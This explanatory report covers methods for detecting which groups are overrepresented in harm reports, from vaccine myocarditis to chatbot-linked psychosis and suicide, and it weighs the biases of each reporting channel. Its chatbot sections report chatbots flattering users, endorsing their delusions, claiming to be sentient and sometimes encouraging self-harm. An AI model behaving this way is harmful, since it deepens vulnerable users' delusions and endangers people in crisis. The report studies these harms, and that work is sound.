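where *β* is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses. If boys are 5% of the people who received a vaccine and *β* is 2, the test looks for evidence that they account for more than 10% of the reports. Disproportionality compares different products, whereas this test compares different users of the same product.

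A group can be overrepresented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. Write *R* for the event that a person sends a report, *Y* for the event that the person suffers the harm, and *G* for membership of the group. By Bayes' rule,

*μ*/*μ*<sub>0</sub> = Pr(*G* | *R*) / Pr(*G*) = Pr(*R* | *G*) / Pr(*R*).

Now let *ρ* be the number of reports per case of harm in the whole population, Pr(*R*)/Pr(*Y*), and let *ρ*<sub>G</sub> be the same ratio within the group. Substituting these gives

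*μ*/*μ*<sub>0</sub> = [Pr(*Y* | *G*) / Pr(*Y*)] × [*ρ*<sub>G</sub>/*ρ*].

The first bracket is the group's *relative risk*, its rate of harm divided by the average rate. The second is its *relative reporting*. Overrepresentation is the product of the two. An analyst can learn only this product from the reports, so they have to assume something about reporting to learn about risk.

Suppose the analyst is confident that no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per case. If a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its relative risk must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

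Under-reporting by a vulnerable group has the opposite effect and can hide a real excess risk. Suppose a product has a million users, of whom 100,000 belong to the group. The average risk of harm is 1 in 1,000 and the group's is 2 in 1,000, so 200 of the 1,000 people harmed are in the group. If one case in ten is reported on average, there are 100 reports. If the group reports only one case in twenty, it accounts for 10 of them. The group's share of reports is then 10%, the same as its share of users, so the doubled risk doesn't show up. Collecting more reports would not help, because the share would stay at 10%. At this reporting rate, the group's relative risk would have to be above 3.5 to exceed a threshold of 1.75.

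The ratio also has an upper limit, which is lower for larger groups, so the test suits minorities better than majorities. A group can send at most all the reports, so *μ*/*μ*<sub>0</sub> cannot exceed 1/*μ*<sub>0</sub>. If women are 55% of users, their ratio cannot exceed 1.82, and a test with *β* = 2 would never flag them even if they suffered all the harm.

### Checking after every report

To detect a problem as soon as the evidence is strong enough, a safety team has to keep checking as reports arrive. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so a team that repeats it after every report will eventually see one by chance. *Sequential tests* set a stricter standard so that the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, *α*. Dai and colleagues adapt two of these tests.

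The first is a version of the *Z-test*, which counts the group's reports and compares the count with a threshold. After *t* reports in total, with *K* groups under test, the threshold is

*tβμ*<sub>0</sub> + *C* √(2.07 *t* ln[*K*(2 + log<sub>2</sub> *t*)<sup>2</sup>/*α*]).

The first term is the largest number of reports the group should send on average if it is not overrepresented by more than a factor of *β*. The second allows for chance and for repeated checking. Setting *C* to 1/2 makes the guarantee hold for any number of reports, which Dai and colleagues call the finite-sample version. The asymptotic version uses a smaller value, √[*βμ*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *βμ*<sub>0</sub>)], which usually gives faster alarms, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports.

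If a group makes up 10% of the population, 29 groups are tested, *β* = 2 and *α* = 0.1, the finite-sample threshold is about 43 reports from that group after 100 reports in total, and about 274 after 1,000. The share of reports needed for an alarm therefore falls from 43% to 27%, and approaches 20% as reports accumulate.

The second method works like a gambler betting against the claim that the group is not overrepresented. The gambler starts with $1 and chooses a stake *λ* between 0 and 1 before each report. If the report comes from the group, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + *λ*(1 − *βμ*<sub>0</sub>); otherwise, it is multiplied by 1 − *λβμ*<sub>0</sub>. With a stake of 0.5 and the same 10% group, these multipliers are 1.4 and 0.9.

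If the group sends 20% of reports, the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If it sends fewer, the gambler loses on average. Under Ville's inequality, a gambler making fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in *W* chance of ever turning $1 into $*W*. A large fortune is therefore strong evidence that the group sends more than 20% of reports. An algorithm adjusts the stake after each report based on the results of the bets so far.

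Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely, so Dai and colleagues use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides *α* by the number of groups. With one group and *α* = 0.1, the gambler must reach $10. With 29 groups, each gambler must reach $290. If half the reports come from the 10% group and the stake stays at 0.5, the fortune grows by 26% with every two reports. It passes $10 after about 20 reports and $290 after about 50. Each tenfold increase in the number of groups adds only another 20 reports to the delay.

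### Rerunning the reports of 2021

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports that concerned COVID-19 vaccines and mentioned myocarditis, in the order the reports had arrived. They defined 29 groups by sex, age band and combinations of the two, and set *α* at 0.1. The table shows how many reports each test needed to raise the alarm and the date it would have done so.

| Group and threshold | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
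|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18 to 29, *β* = 2 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| Men 18 to 29, *β* = 3 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |
| Males 12 to 17, *β* = 2 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |
| Males 12 to 17, *β* = 3 | 324 (18 May) | 612 (6 June) | 302 (15 May) |

At *β* = 2, the betting test would have flagged young men two months before the CDC's panel saw an excess in VAERS on 24 May. It would have flagged adolescents on 8 May, two days before the vaccine was authorised for ages 12 to 15, so the reports that triggered that flag must have been almost entirely about boys aged 16 and 17.

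The choice of *β* = 2 depends on an assumption about mistaken reports. Let *f* be the rate at which unharmed members of a group send reports and *h* the rate at which harmed members do, each divided by the average reporting rate for the whole population. The group's true rate of harm is then

(*μ*/*μ*<sub>0</sub> − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

Dai and colleagues assumed that *f* was at most 2 for any group. Mistaken reports alone then couldn't raise the ratio above 2, so a higher ratio would mean that some members of the group really had myocarditis.

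The formula can also give a rough rate of myocarditis. VAERS received about 10 myocarditis reports per million people vaccinated. If half of all cases led to a report, a person with myocarditis was about 48,000 times as likely as the average vaccinated person to be reported as a case. If every report was also correct, a group with a ratio of 3 would have a rate of 3/48,000, or about 62 cases per million people. This is close to the rates that Oster and colleagues found in young men, but it depends heavily on the guess that doctors and patients reported half the cases.

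A more serious problem with reading the February and March alarms as evidence against the vaccine is that the test compares young men with other vaccinated people, and young men get more myocarditis anyway. In the week after a dose, Oster and colleagues expected 1.76 coincidental cases per million among men aged 18 to 24, against 0.47 to 1.00 in the groups aged 30 to 64. Young men would have been overrepresented by a factor of about two even if the vaccine were harmless. The alarms at *β* = 3 are harder to dismiss this way, and the betting test reached that level on 5 April, still seven weeks before the panel saw the excess. An analyst who had background rates for each group could build them into the comparison, but the test was meant to work without them.

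Publicity could have affected the alarms for adolescents. The Israeli cases became news in late April, after all the alarms for men aged 18 to 29 but before any for adolescents. Parents and doctors who had read about young men with chest pain may have been more likely to report it in a teenage boy, which would have raised that group's relative reporting. The confirmed cases in the health plans' records show that the risk to adolescents was real, but not that the test would have found it as early without the publicity.

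The order of the reports also helped the tests raise an alarm early. In the real sequence, the finite-sample test raised an alarm after 69 reports and the betting test after 61. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports at random 100 times, the finite-sample test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in only about 20 of the shuffled sequences, and the betting test in about 80. Young men probably made up a larger share of the early reports because most adolescents could not yet get the vaccine.

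### Choosing the event and measuring the groups

Dai and colleagues knew that myocarditis was the event to test. They suggest that the case reports of early 2021 could have prompted someone to choose it. The authorities had been watching for it since December 2020, so the choice did not require hindsight. Testing a list of events would not have been much slower. Checking all 23 of the health plans' outcomes in all 29 groups would take 667 tests, so each gambler would have to reach $6,670 instead of $290. In the example above, where half the reports came from one group, that takes about 76 reports instead of 50. But a harm that nobody had listed would still go untested.

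The test also requires the population shares. The government's vaccination data gave separate totals for age and for sex, but not for combinations such as men aged 18 to 29. Dai and colleagues estimated each combination by multiplying the age group's share by the sex's share. If 15% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and 47% were male, the estimate for young men would be 7.05%.

This works only if the proportion of men is the same at every age. Suppose young men were slower than young women to get vaccinated and made up only 35% of the vaccinated people in their age band. Their true share would be 5.25%, and if they accounted for 14.1% of the reports, they would be overrepresented 2.7 times, but the estimate would be 2. The error would delay the alarm. If men were instead 60% of the age band, the true ratio would be 1.6, and the estimate of 2 would be too high. The sequential guarantee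 does not cover such errors, because it assumes the shares are correct.

The shares also changed during the campaign as younger people became eligible. Dai and colleagues say their tests can handle shares that change over time, but they present the method with fixed shares. A share from late in the campaign would overstate how many young people had received the vaccine in February, so it would tend to delay early alarms rather than cause false ones.

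### Small groups are found last

If two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, both tests tend to find the larger one first. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the population and another 1%, and each sends three times its share of reports, with *β* = 2 and 29 groups as before. The larger group sends 30% of the reports, ten percentage points above its threshold of 20%, while the smaller group sends 3%, one point above its threshold of 2%. The number of reports the Z-test needs grows roughly with the inverse square of this gap. By the formula above, the finite-sample version needs about 540 reports to flag the larger group and about 59,000 to flag the smaller one.

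The betting test performs much better. With the best possible stake, it would need about 200 reports to detect harm to the larger group, including about 60 from that group. For the smaller group, it would need about 2,600, including about 77 from that group. The test therefore needs a similar number of reports from either group, but they take far longer to accumulate from the smaller one.

Dai and colleagues ran into this problem in a second experiment, on mortgages. The news site The Markup had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints from rejected applicants could have revealed these disparities. They used data on 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and divided them by race, sex and age into 115 groups, some with as little as 0.1% of applicants. They counted applicants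 as harmed if a lender rejected them despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, the probability of complaining ranged from 0.9 for applicants with the healthiest finances to 0.1 for those who were struggling. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. The third reversed the first pattern, so that people with poor finances complained most and those wrongly refused complained least. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings.

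| Who complains | Highest relative reporting of any group | Reports to first alarm, *β* = 1.2 | Relative risk of that group | Reports to first alarm, *β* = 1.8 | Relative risk of that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly healthy applicants | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly struggling applicants | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

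The alarm came sooner when complaints were less accurate, because mistaken complaints made some groups look more overrepresented than their risk warranted. Even so, the first group flagged usually had a substantially raised risk. The mathematics did not guarantee this, because with a relative reporting of up to 2.7, a flag at *β* = 1.2 implies only that the relative risk is at least 0.44, so a flagged group could suffer less harm than average.

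Raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test find groups at greater risk, but it then needed 11 to 26 times as many reports. The finite-sample Z-test did worse, and under the first pattern it never raised an alarm at *β* = 1.8 within 40,000 reports. The asymptotic version was fast but less reliable. When complaints came mostly from struggling applicants and *β* was 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The average was 1.47 at *β* = 1.4 and 1.58 at *β* = 1.8, so the low figure may be a quirk of that setting. Dai and colleagues prefer the betting test and recommend starting with a low *β* and raising it, which does not weaken the guarantee against false alarms.

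Simulated applicants with the same finances were equally likely to complain, whatever their race, age or sex. Real groups may differ in whether they know that a complaints system exists, trust it or recognise that something has gone wrong. The experiment therefore did not include a harmed group that stays silent for reasons other than its finances, the case where the derivation predicts that a doubled risk can go undetected.

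## Who appears in reports of chatbot harm: users, families, newspapers and clinics

Dai and colleagues' test needs reports about a product to arrive in one place, with the age and sex of each person harmed, but reports of mental harm from chatbots are scattered. Some users and relatives fill in a support group's web form, some bereaved parents sue, journalists investigate a few cases, and psychiatrists mention chatbots in patients' notes. Different people use each channel, so who appears to be harmed depends on the channel. In reports to one support group, about one in eight people who described harm to themselves was under 18, compared with one in 90 people whose harm was reported by a relative or friend.

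### Reports from users and from their families

The Human Line Project, based in Montreal, supports people who say that a chatbot harmed them emotionally. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses accounts that people sent through the project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and answers with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from people describing someone else's. Of those 90, first-degree relatives wrote 40 and partners wrote 27.

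Two raters with clinical experience read each account. They found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), most often a belief that the AI was conscious. In about half of those, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. The median age was 35. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four second-hand accounts described a suicide.

| | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
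|---|---|---|
| Median age | 30 | 38 |
| Under 18 | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Used the chatbot for companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Admitted to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

The percentages for under-18s represent 12 people in the first-hand accounts and one in the second-hand accounts. If minors were equally likely to appear in either group, a split at least this skewed towards first-hand accounts would occur by chance about once in 600 times. Partners and former partners wrote 30 of the second-hand accounts, and few minors have a partner who would write one. But this explains little of the gap, because the other second-hand accounts still include only one minor among 60 people.

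One likely reason is that parents often don't know what their children say to a chatbot. They may mistake a teenager's withdrawal for ordinary teenage behaviour, whereas a husband who says ChatGPT is alive is hard to overlook. The second-hand form may also have led relatives to think of adult problems, because its list of harms included divorce and the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child. But it also included a question about whether the affected person was a minor, so its designers evidently expected some parents to use it. Parents of badly harmed children may have gone to lawyers or journalists instead. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the 12 minors whether a parent knew about the problem would test the first one.

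Loss of insight, which means not recognising a delusion as a symptom of illness, affects a different group. A man who believes he has awakened a conscious being inside ChatGPT does not think the chatbot has harmed him, so he has no reason to report it. He may write to a support group after he recovers, or his wife may write while he is still ill. Consistent with this, all eight accounts that mentioned recovery were first-hand, while 24 of the 30 that described continuing symptoms were second-hand.

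Morrin and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that relatives write mainly about the most severe or conspicuous cases. Hospital admissions give this only limited support, since overall admissions and involuntary admissions (8.4% and 8.9%) were both about equally common in the two groups. Loss of insight therefore probably keeps some people from reporting. Self-reports alone would undercount people who are still psychotic, and family reports alone would undercount teenagers. Both may miss a psychotic person who has cut off his family.

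Some of the other differences in the table come from the forms. The second-hand form included a direct question about withdrawal from real-world relationships, which probably raised the figure for isolation. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% counts only those that relatives happened to mention. The data are also weak evidence about sex. Raters knew the sex of only six people in the first-hand accounts. Men outnumbered women by 55 to 25 overall, but 74 of those 80 people came from second-hand accounts, where some relatives may have answered the question "What is your gender?" about themselves.

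The accounts are weak evidence that chatbots caused the harm. Nobody checked them against medical records, and the raters agreed only moderately on whether an account described delusions. More than half of those who reported harm to themselves had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and some would have become ill again without a chatbot. About 30% had turned to the chatbot for emotional support, so the distress that led them to use it may also explain the harm. Studies of antidepressants face the same problem, called confounding by indication.

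The timing is suggestive but no more than that. Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the same month it gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. But the number of users was growing too, and people who found a form in August 2025 would naturally write about recent events. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection" and do not estimate how common the harm is. (Two of them receive OpenAI funding for other research, and the head of the Human Line Project is a co-author.)

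### Newspapers and lawsuits

Press coverage involves much younger people and more often describes deaths. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for English and French articles about specific people whose mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. They found 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

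Of the 71 articles, 21 concerned minors, and 19 of those described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 articles about adults. This suggests that newspapers seldom write about a minor who hasn't died, whereas they will write about an adult's delusions even when there is no death. It does not mean that chatbots are more lethal to teenagers than to adults. The 12 minors who wrote to the Human Line Project had survived, and the press rarely covers such cases.

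The review's percentages count articles, so a widely covered death counts many times. If ten newspapers reported one boy's suicide and one reported one man's time in hospital, ten of the 11 articles would describe a dead minor, though only one of the two people was a minor. Chung and colleagues linked articles about the same case but gave their main results by article, so readers cannot tell from those results how many of the 36 people were minors or how many died. Similarly, 51 of the 61 articles that gave the person's sex were about men or boys, but many of them may describe the same few people.

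The search went back to November 2022, but every article that met the criteria appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, after newspapers had first reported the two best-known deaths. The team read only the first 100 results for each query, which may have favoured recent stories.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine as examples of teenage suicides that the media covered widely. Setzer was 14 and used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company in Florida in 2024, and it agreed to settle in January 2026, as did its co-defendant, Google. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt after several lawsuits over minors' deaths and trouble earning revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once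 Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Raine was 16 and used ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and that November the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

Both companies changed their products after these cases became public. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT would point users in distress to sources of help such as crisis lines, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s. As with codeine, a few detailed cases were enough to prompt action before anyone had measured the risk. The evidence about cause was weaker than for codeine, where a blood sample can show too much morphine. No comparable test can show what a conversation did to a teenager who died.

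According to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included delusions and suicide. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued the company in a single week of October 2026. That same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

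A count of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. The eight states coordinated their complaints, which share long identical passages, so treating each complaint as a separate report would count much of the same material eight times. Lawsuits also attract coverage, and coverage may lead other families to lawyers. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. They point out that a suit gives journalists named people, documents and a ready-made story, and that deaths are more likely than milder harms to end up in court. Lawsuits distorted the osteonecrosis drug reports in a similar way.

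A lawsuit can still produce evidence that other channels lack, because a court can order a company to hand over its records of a person's conversations. If the case reaches a verdict, the court decides whether the product contributed to that person's death. A settlement ends the case without a decision on that question, and even a verdict can't be used to estimate how often such deaths occur.

News articles provide less evidence about what caused the reported harm. Most of the 71 articles in the review relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents. Only four mentioned an alternative explanation for what had happened.

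Press reports cannot show that suicide is more common among chatbot users. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. If they died by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 81,000 suicides among them annually even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% increase would add 810 deaths. Newspapers could report many suicides among users with or without such an increase.

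### A search of psychiatric records in Denmark

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, began receiving messages about chatbots in 2023 from users "and especially from their relatives", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. These messages were in effect spontaneous reports. He and his colleagues Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen then looked for cases that clinicians had already recorded.

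*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the three researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients treated by the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The records contained more than ten million notes by staff. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants or misspellings of each, such as "ChatGBT". ChatGPT had suggested the variants.

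The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently to judge whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that it might have in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to count or restrict calories, for example. Other patients had become manic, or had consulted the chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

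The notes also described 32 patients who had used a chatbot in ways that might benefit their mental health, such as understanding their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and another 20 who had used one for practical tasks. A form for reporting only harm, like the Human Line Project's, will collect few accounts of helpful use. The similar numbers of helped and harmed patients in the notes do not show that benefits and harms are equally common, because a psychiatrist has much more reason to record that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's paranoia than that it helped him with an everyday task.

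The study resembles active surveillance because it covers every patient of one health service, but the researchers did not know how many of those patients used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) reports that about 25% to 50% of people in various surveys used chatbots for mental health. Those surveys covered the general population or existing chatbot users, and figures for psychiatric patients are largely missing. If even a quarter of the Danish patients had used chatbots this way, that would be about 13,500 people, and it would have appeared in the notes of fewer than one in 100 of them. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 7 in 10,000, but this is only the share of patients whose notes recorded a possible harm.

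The same gap makes the trend hard to read. Chatbots appeared in the notes more and more often, but the number of recorded harms in any period is the product of three things:

patients who use chatbots × share of them harmed × chance that a clinician records it.

If chatbots harmed 100 patients every year, and clinicians recorded 2% of the cases in the first year and 20% in the third, the count would rise from two to 20 even though the harm had not changed. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the actual increase in recorded cases to greater awareness of the technology among staff. News coverage can also increase recording, because a psychiatrist who has read about chatbots and delusions is more likely to ask about them. This is stimulated reporting inside a medical record. Østergaard also thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", which is compatible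 with greater awareness because clinicians can record a growing share of cases and still miss most of them.

Routine questions would remove much of this distortion. If staff asked every new patient which chatbots they used and for how long, the clinic would have a true denominator, and the trend would no longer depend on which staff thought to ask. The clinic could also compare patients who used chatbots heavily with similar patients who did not.

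The patients' ages suggest that the study missed teenagers. At least a quarter of the 54,000 patients were 17 or younger, but at least three quarters of the 38 with a possible harm were 22 or older. This difference arose mainly before the researchers judged whether anyone was harmed, since at least three quarters of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot were 21 or older. Some of the youngest patients were probably too young to use a chatbot, but others may have used one without telling their psychiatrist. The search terms could also have missed some teenagers, because a note containing "Character.AI" but not "chatbot" would not have matched. All ten articles about Character.AI in the media review concerned minors.

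Danish privacy rules limit what is known about the 38 patients. The researchers could not publish any count below five, because it might identify someone, so there is no figure for mania or depression. Splitting the patients by age, sex and diagnosis would leave mostly counts too small to publish.

A clinician's note is better evidence than a web form that someone was ill, but not much better evidence that a chatbot caused the illness. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a patient whose chatbot had endorsed his delusions. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause of the psychosis. Psychiatrists may also lack the most important evidence, because some patients tell their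 doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots.

### Conversations that users donated

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and used Google's Gemini 3 to apply them to every message. People checked a sample of 560 messages, and the model's coding matched their majority judgment 78% of the time.

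The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic talk may have kept people chatting, or people who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to talk romantically.

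Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. An automated count of violent messages would therefore have been 62% too high, leaving aside any that the model missed. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

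Chat logs settle some questions that recollection cannot, such as whether a belief appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the chatbot challenged it. They also don't depend on the user recognizing the delusion, since they record what the person wrote while still deluded. In this respect they resemble the blood tests in the codeine cases.

A doctor can compare a blood test with a known therapeutic range, but no such range exists for chatbot flattery. Moore and colleagues had no logs from similar people who used chatbots heavily without becoming deluded. If those people received just as much flattery, flattery alone would not explain why the 19 users in the study were harmed. A fairer comparison would match each harmed user with several unharmed users of the same age who spent as many hours on the same model.

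The study doesn't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users, because the team left out logs that showed no sign of them. It also has almost no information about subgroups. Only four participants, three men and a woman between 30 and 55, gave their age and sex, so readers can't tell whether any of the others was a teenager.

Some of the logs from the 19 participants in the chat-log study came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some of the participants after investigating their stories. One person could therefore appear in the support group's survey, the chat-log study, a newspaper and a lawsuit, so four sources that seem to confirm one another might partly describe the same people. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from both the survey answers and the logs before passing them on. This protected people's privacy but prevented outside researchers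 from matching the two sets to find duplicates.

### Incident databases and overlapping identities

Researchers have also tried to count who was harmed by combining public reports. In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to read 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers harm from all kinds of AI, including chatbots, faked images and facial recognition. The model identified 1,513 harmed subjects and features such as their age, sex, race and class, with 98% accuracy.

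Bogucka and colleagues looked for *intersectional* harms, which depend on a combination of features and would not show up in a count of each feature alone. Suppose 10% of the people harmed are adolescents and 30% are female. If the two features were unrelated, 3% would be adolescent girls. If 9% were, the combination would be three times as common as the separate totals suggest. The researchers found harm amplified up to threefold for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. They also found that age featured in documented harms about as often as race or gender did, although risk assessments that consider combinations at all concentrate on race and gender.

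The finding about girls seems to contradict the media review, in which most articles were about men and boys, probably because the database covers different products. The first incident on the AI Incident Database's *Adolescent girls* page, with 57 reports, concerns fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school. Those girls did not have to use an AI system to be harmed by one. To calculate their risk, an analyst would need to know how many girls' photographs were available to misuse, whereas calculating the risk of chatbot delusions requires the number of people who use chatbots. Combining the two kinds of harm can show that a group deserves attention, but not which product to investigate.

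A group can also be overrepresented in the database because harms to it are reported more often, rather than because it is harmed more, as in the formula of Dai and colleagues. Politicians are tempting targets for faked videos, but journalists also cover them closely. The threefold figure for political elites probably reflects both, and the two effects can't be separated using the database. Small errors also matter more at intersections of groups. If 2% of the 1,513 subjects were recorded incorrectly, that would be about 30 people, too few to affect the total for women but possibly enough to distort the figure for a group of a few dozen.

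*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how such differences build up. A harm enters a public database only if it is detectable, someone recognises it as an AI failure, a record survives, someone reports it, the database picks up the report, and the case fits the database's definition. If harms to one group pass each of these six steps 80% of the time, and harms to another group pass each step 50% of the time, the database would include 26% of the first group's harms and 1.6% of the second's. With equal numbers of people harmed, the first group would appear about 17 times as often. The framework predicts the best coverage for sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who has money and is willing to speak out. A teenager who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot and tells nobody might not pass even the first step.

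These databases are therefore useful for identifying kinds of harm, but their counts are a poor measure of how often those harms happen. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an earlier analysis of the groups harmed in the AI Incident Database, says that its results do not represent AI harms in general. The database also seldom contains the medical evidence needed to judge what caused a harm.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies the harm in 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. It separates harms to people who used the system from harms to others, but does not otherwise record who was hurt, such as a child who used the system, a child who appeared in an image, or a parent. It also does not record whether a case came to light through a newspaper, a school complaint, a platform's own report or a regulator's files. The researchers recommend adding both,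 which would let analysts calculate each age group's share separately for each channel. The overall share depends partly on the mix of channels. In the Human Line Project's data, for example, minors made up 7% of all accounts. With the same number of minors harmed, that figure would have been 9% if two thirds of the accounts had been first-hand and 4% if one quarter had been.

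## What a chatbot company can measure about teenagers and people in crisis

A chatbot company can search its users' conversations for signs of harm without waiting for someone to report it. Measurements from the company's own logs, accounts and classifiers (software that sorts conversations or users into categories) are called *provider usage data*, and outsiders can seldom check them. In October 2025 OpenAI used such data to estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate combined all ages. OpenAI has since begun sorting its users into teenagers and adults, so it could now calculate a figure for teenagers, but sorting errors would distort it.

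### How OpenAI arrived at 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining signs of distress and good and bad replies to them. OpenAI then used software to look for matching conversations in ordinary use. It also tested two versions of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress.

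| | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies in ordinary use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Good replies in hard tests, earlier GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Good replies in hard tests, updated GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |

About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts 0.15% of them at 1.2 million people and 0.07% at 560,000. Some people appear in more than one category.

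More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers for OpenAI, advised on its approach and rated replies. In a comparison of more than 1,800 replies, they found 39% to 52% fewer poor ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts using the same guides often disagree about what a good reply is. They rated what the chatbot wrote, and OpenAI describes no clinical check on whether the people in the flagged conversations were suicidal.

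Such a check would matter because suicidal planning is rare among users, and when a condition is rare, a classifier can produce as many false alarms as correct detections. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Suppose 0.1% of the 800 million users, or 800,000 people, were planning suicide. A classifier that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 other users would flag 640,000 real cases and about 560,000 mistaken ones, or 0.15% of users in total. If it wrongly flagged 14 in every 10,000, the estimate would rise to 0.22% although nobody's behaviour had changed. OpenAI does not report either error rate, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably and that later figures may not be comparable.

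These errors may also differ by age. If teenagers joke about death more often than adults, the classifier might wrongly flag 14 in 10,000 teenagers and 7 in 10,000 adults. Teenagers would then seem at higher risk even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

OpenAI did not break down any of its figures by age. If 5% of weekly users were teenagers, an average of 0.15% would be compatible with any rate among teenagers from zero to 3%. For example, rates of 0.34% among teenagers and 0.14% among adults would give that average.

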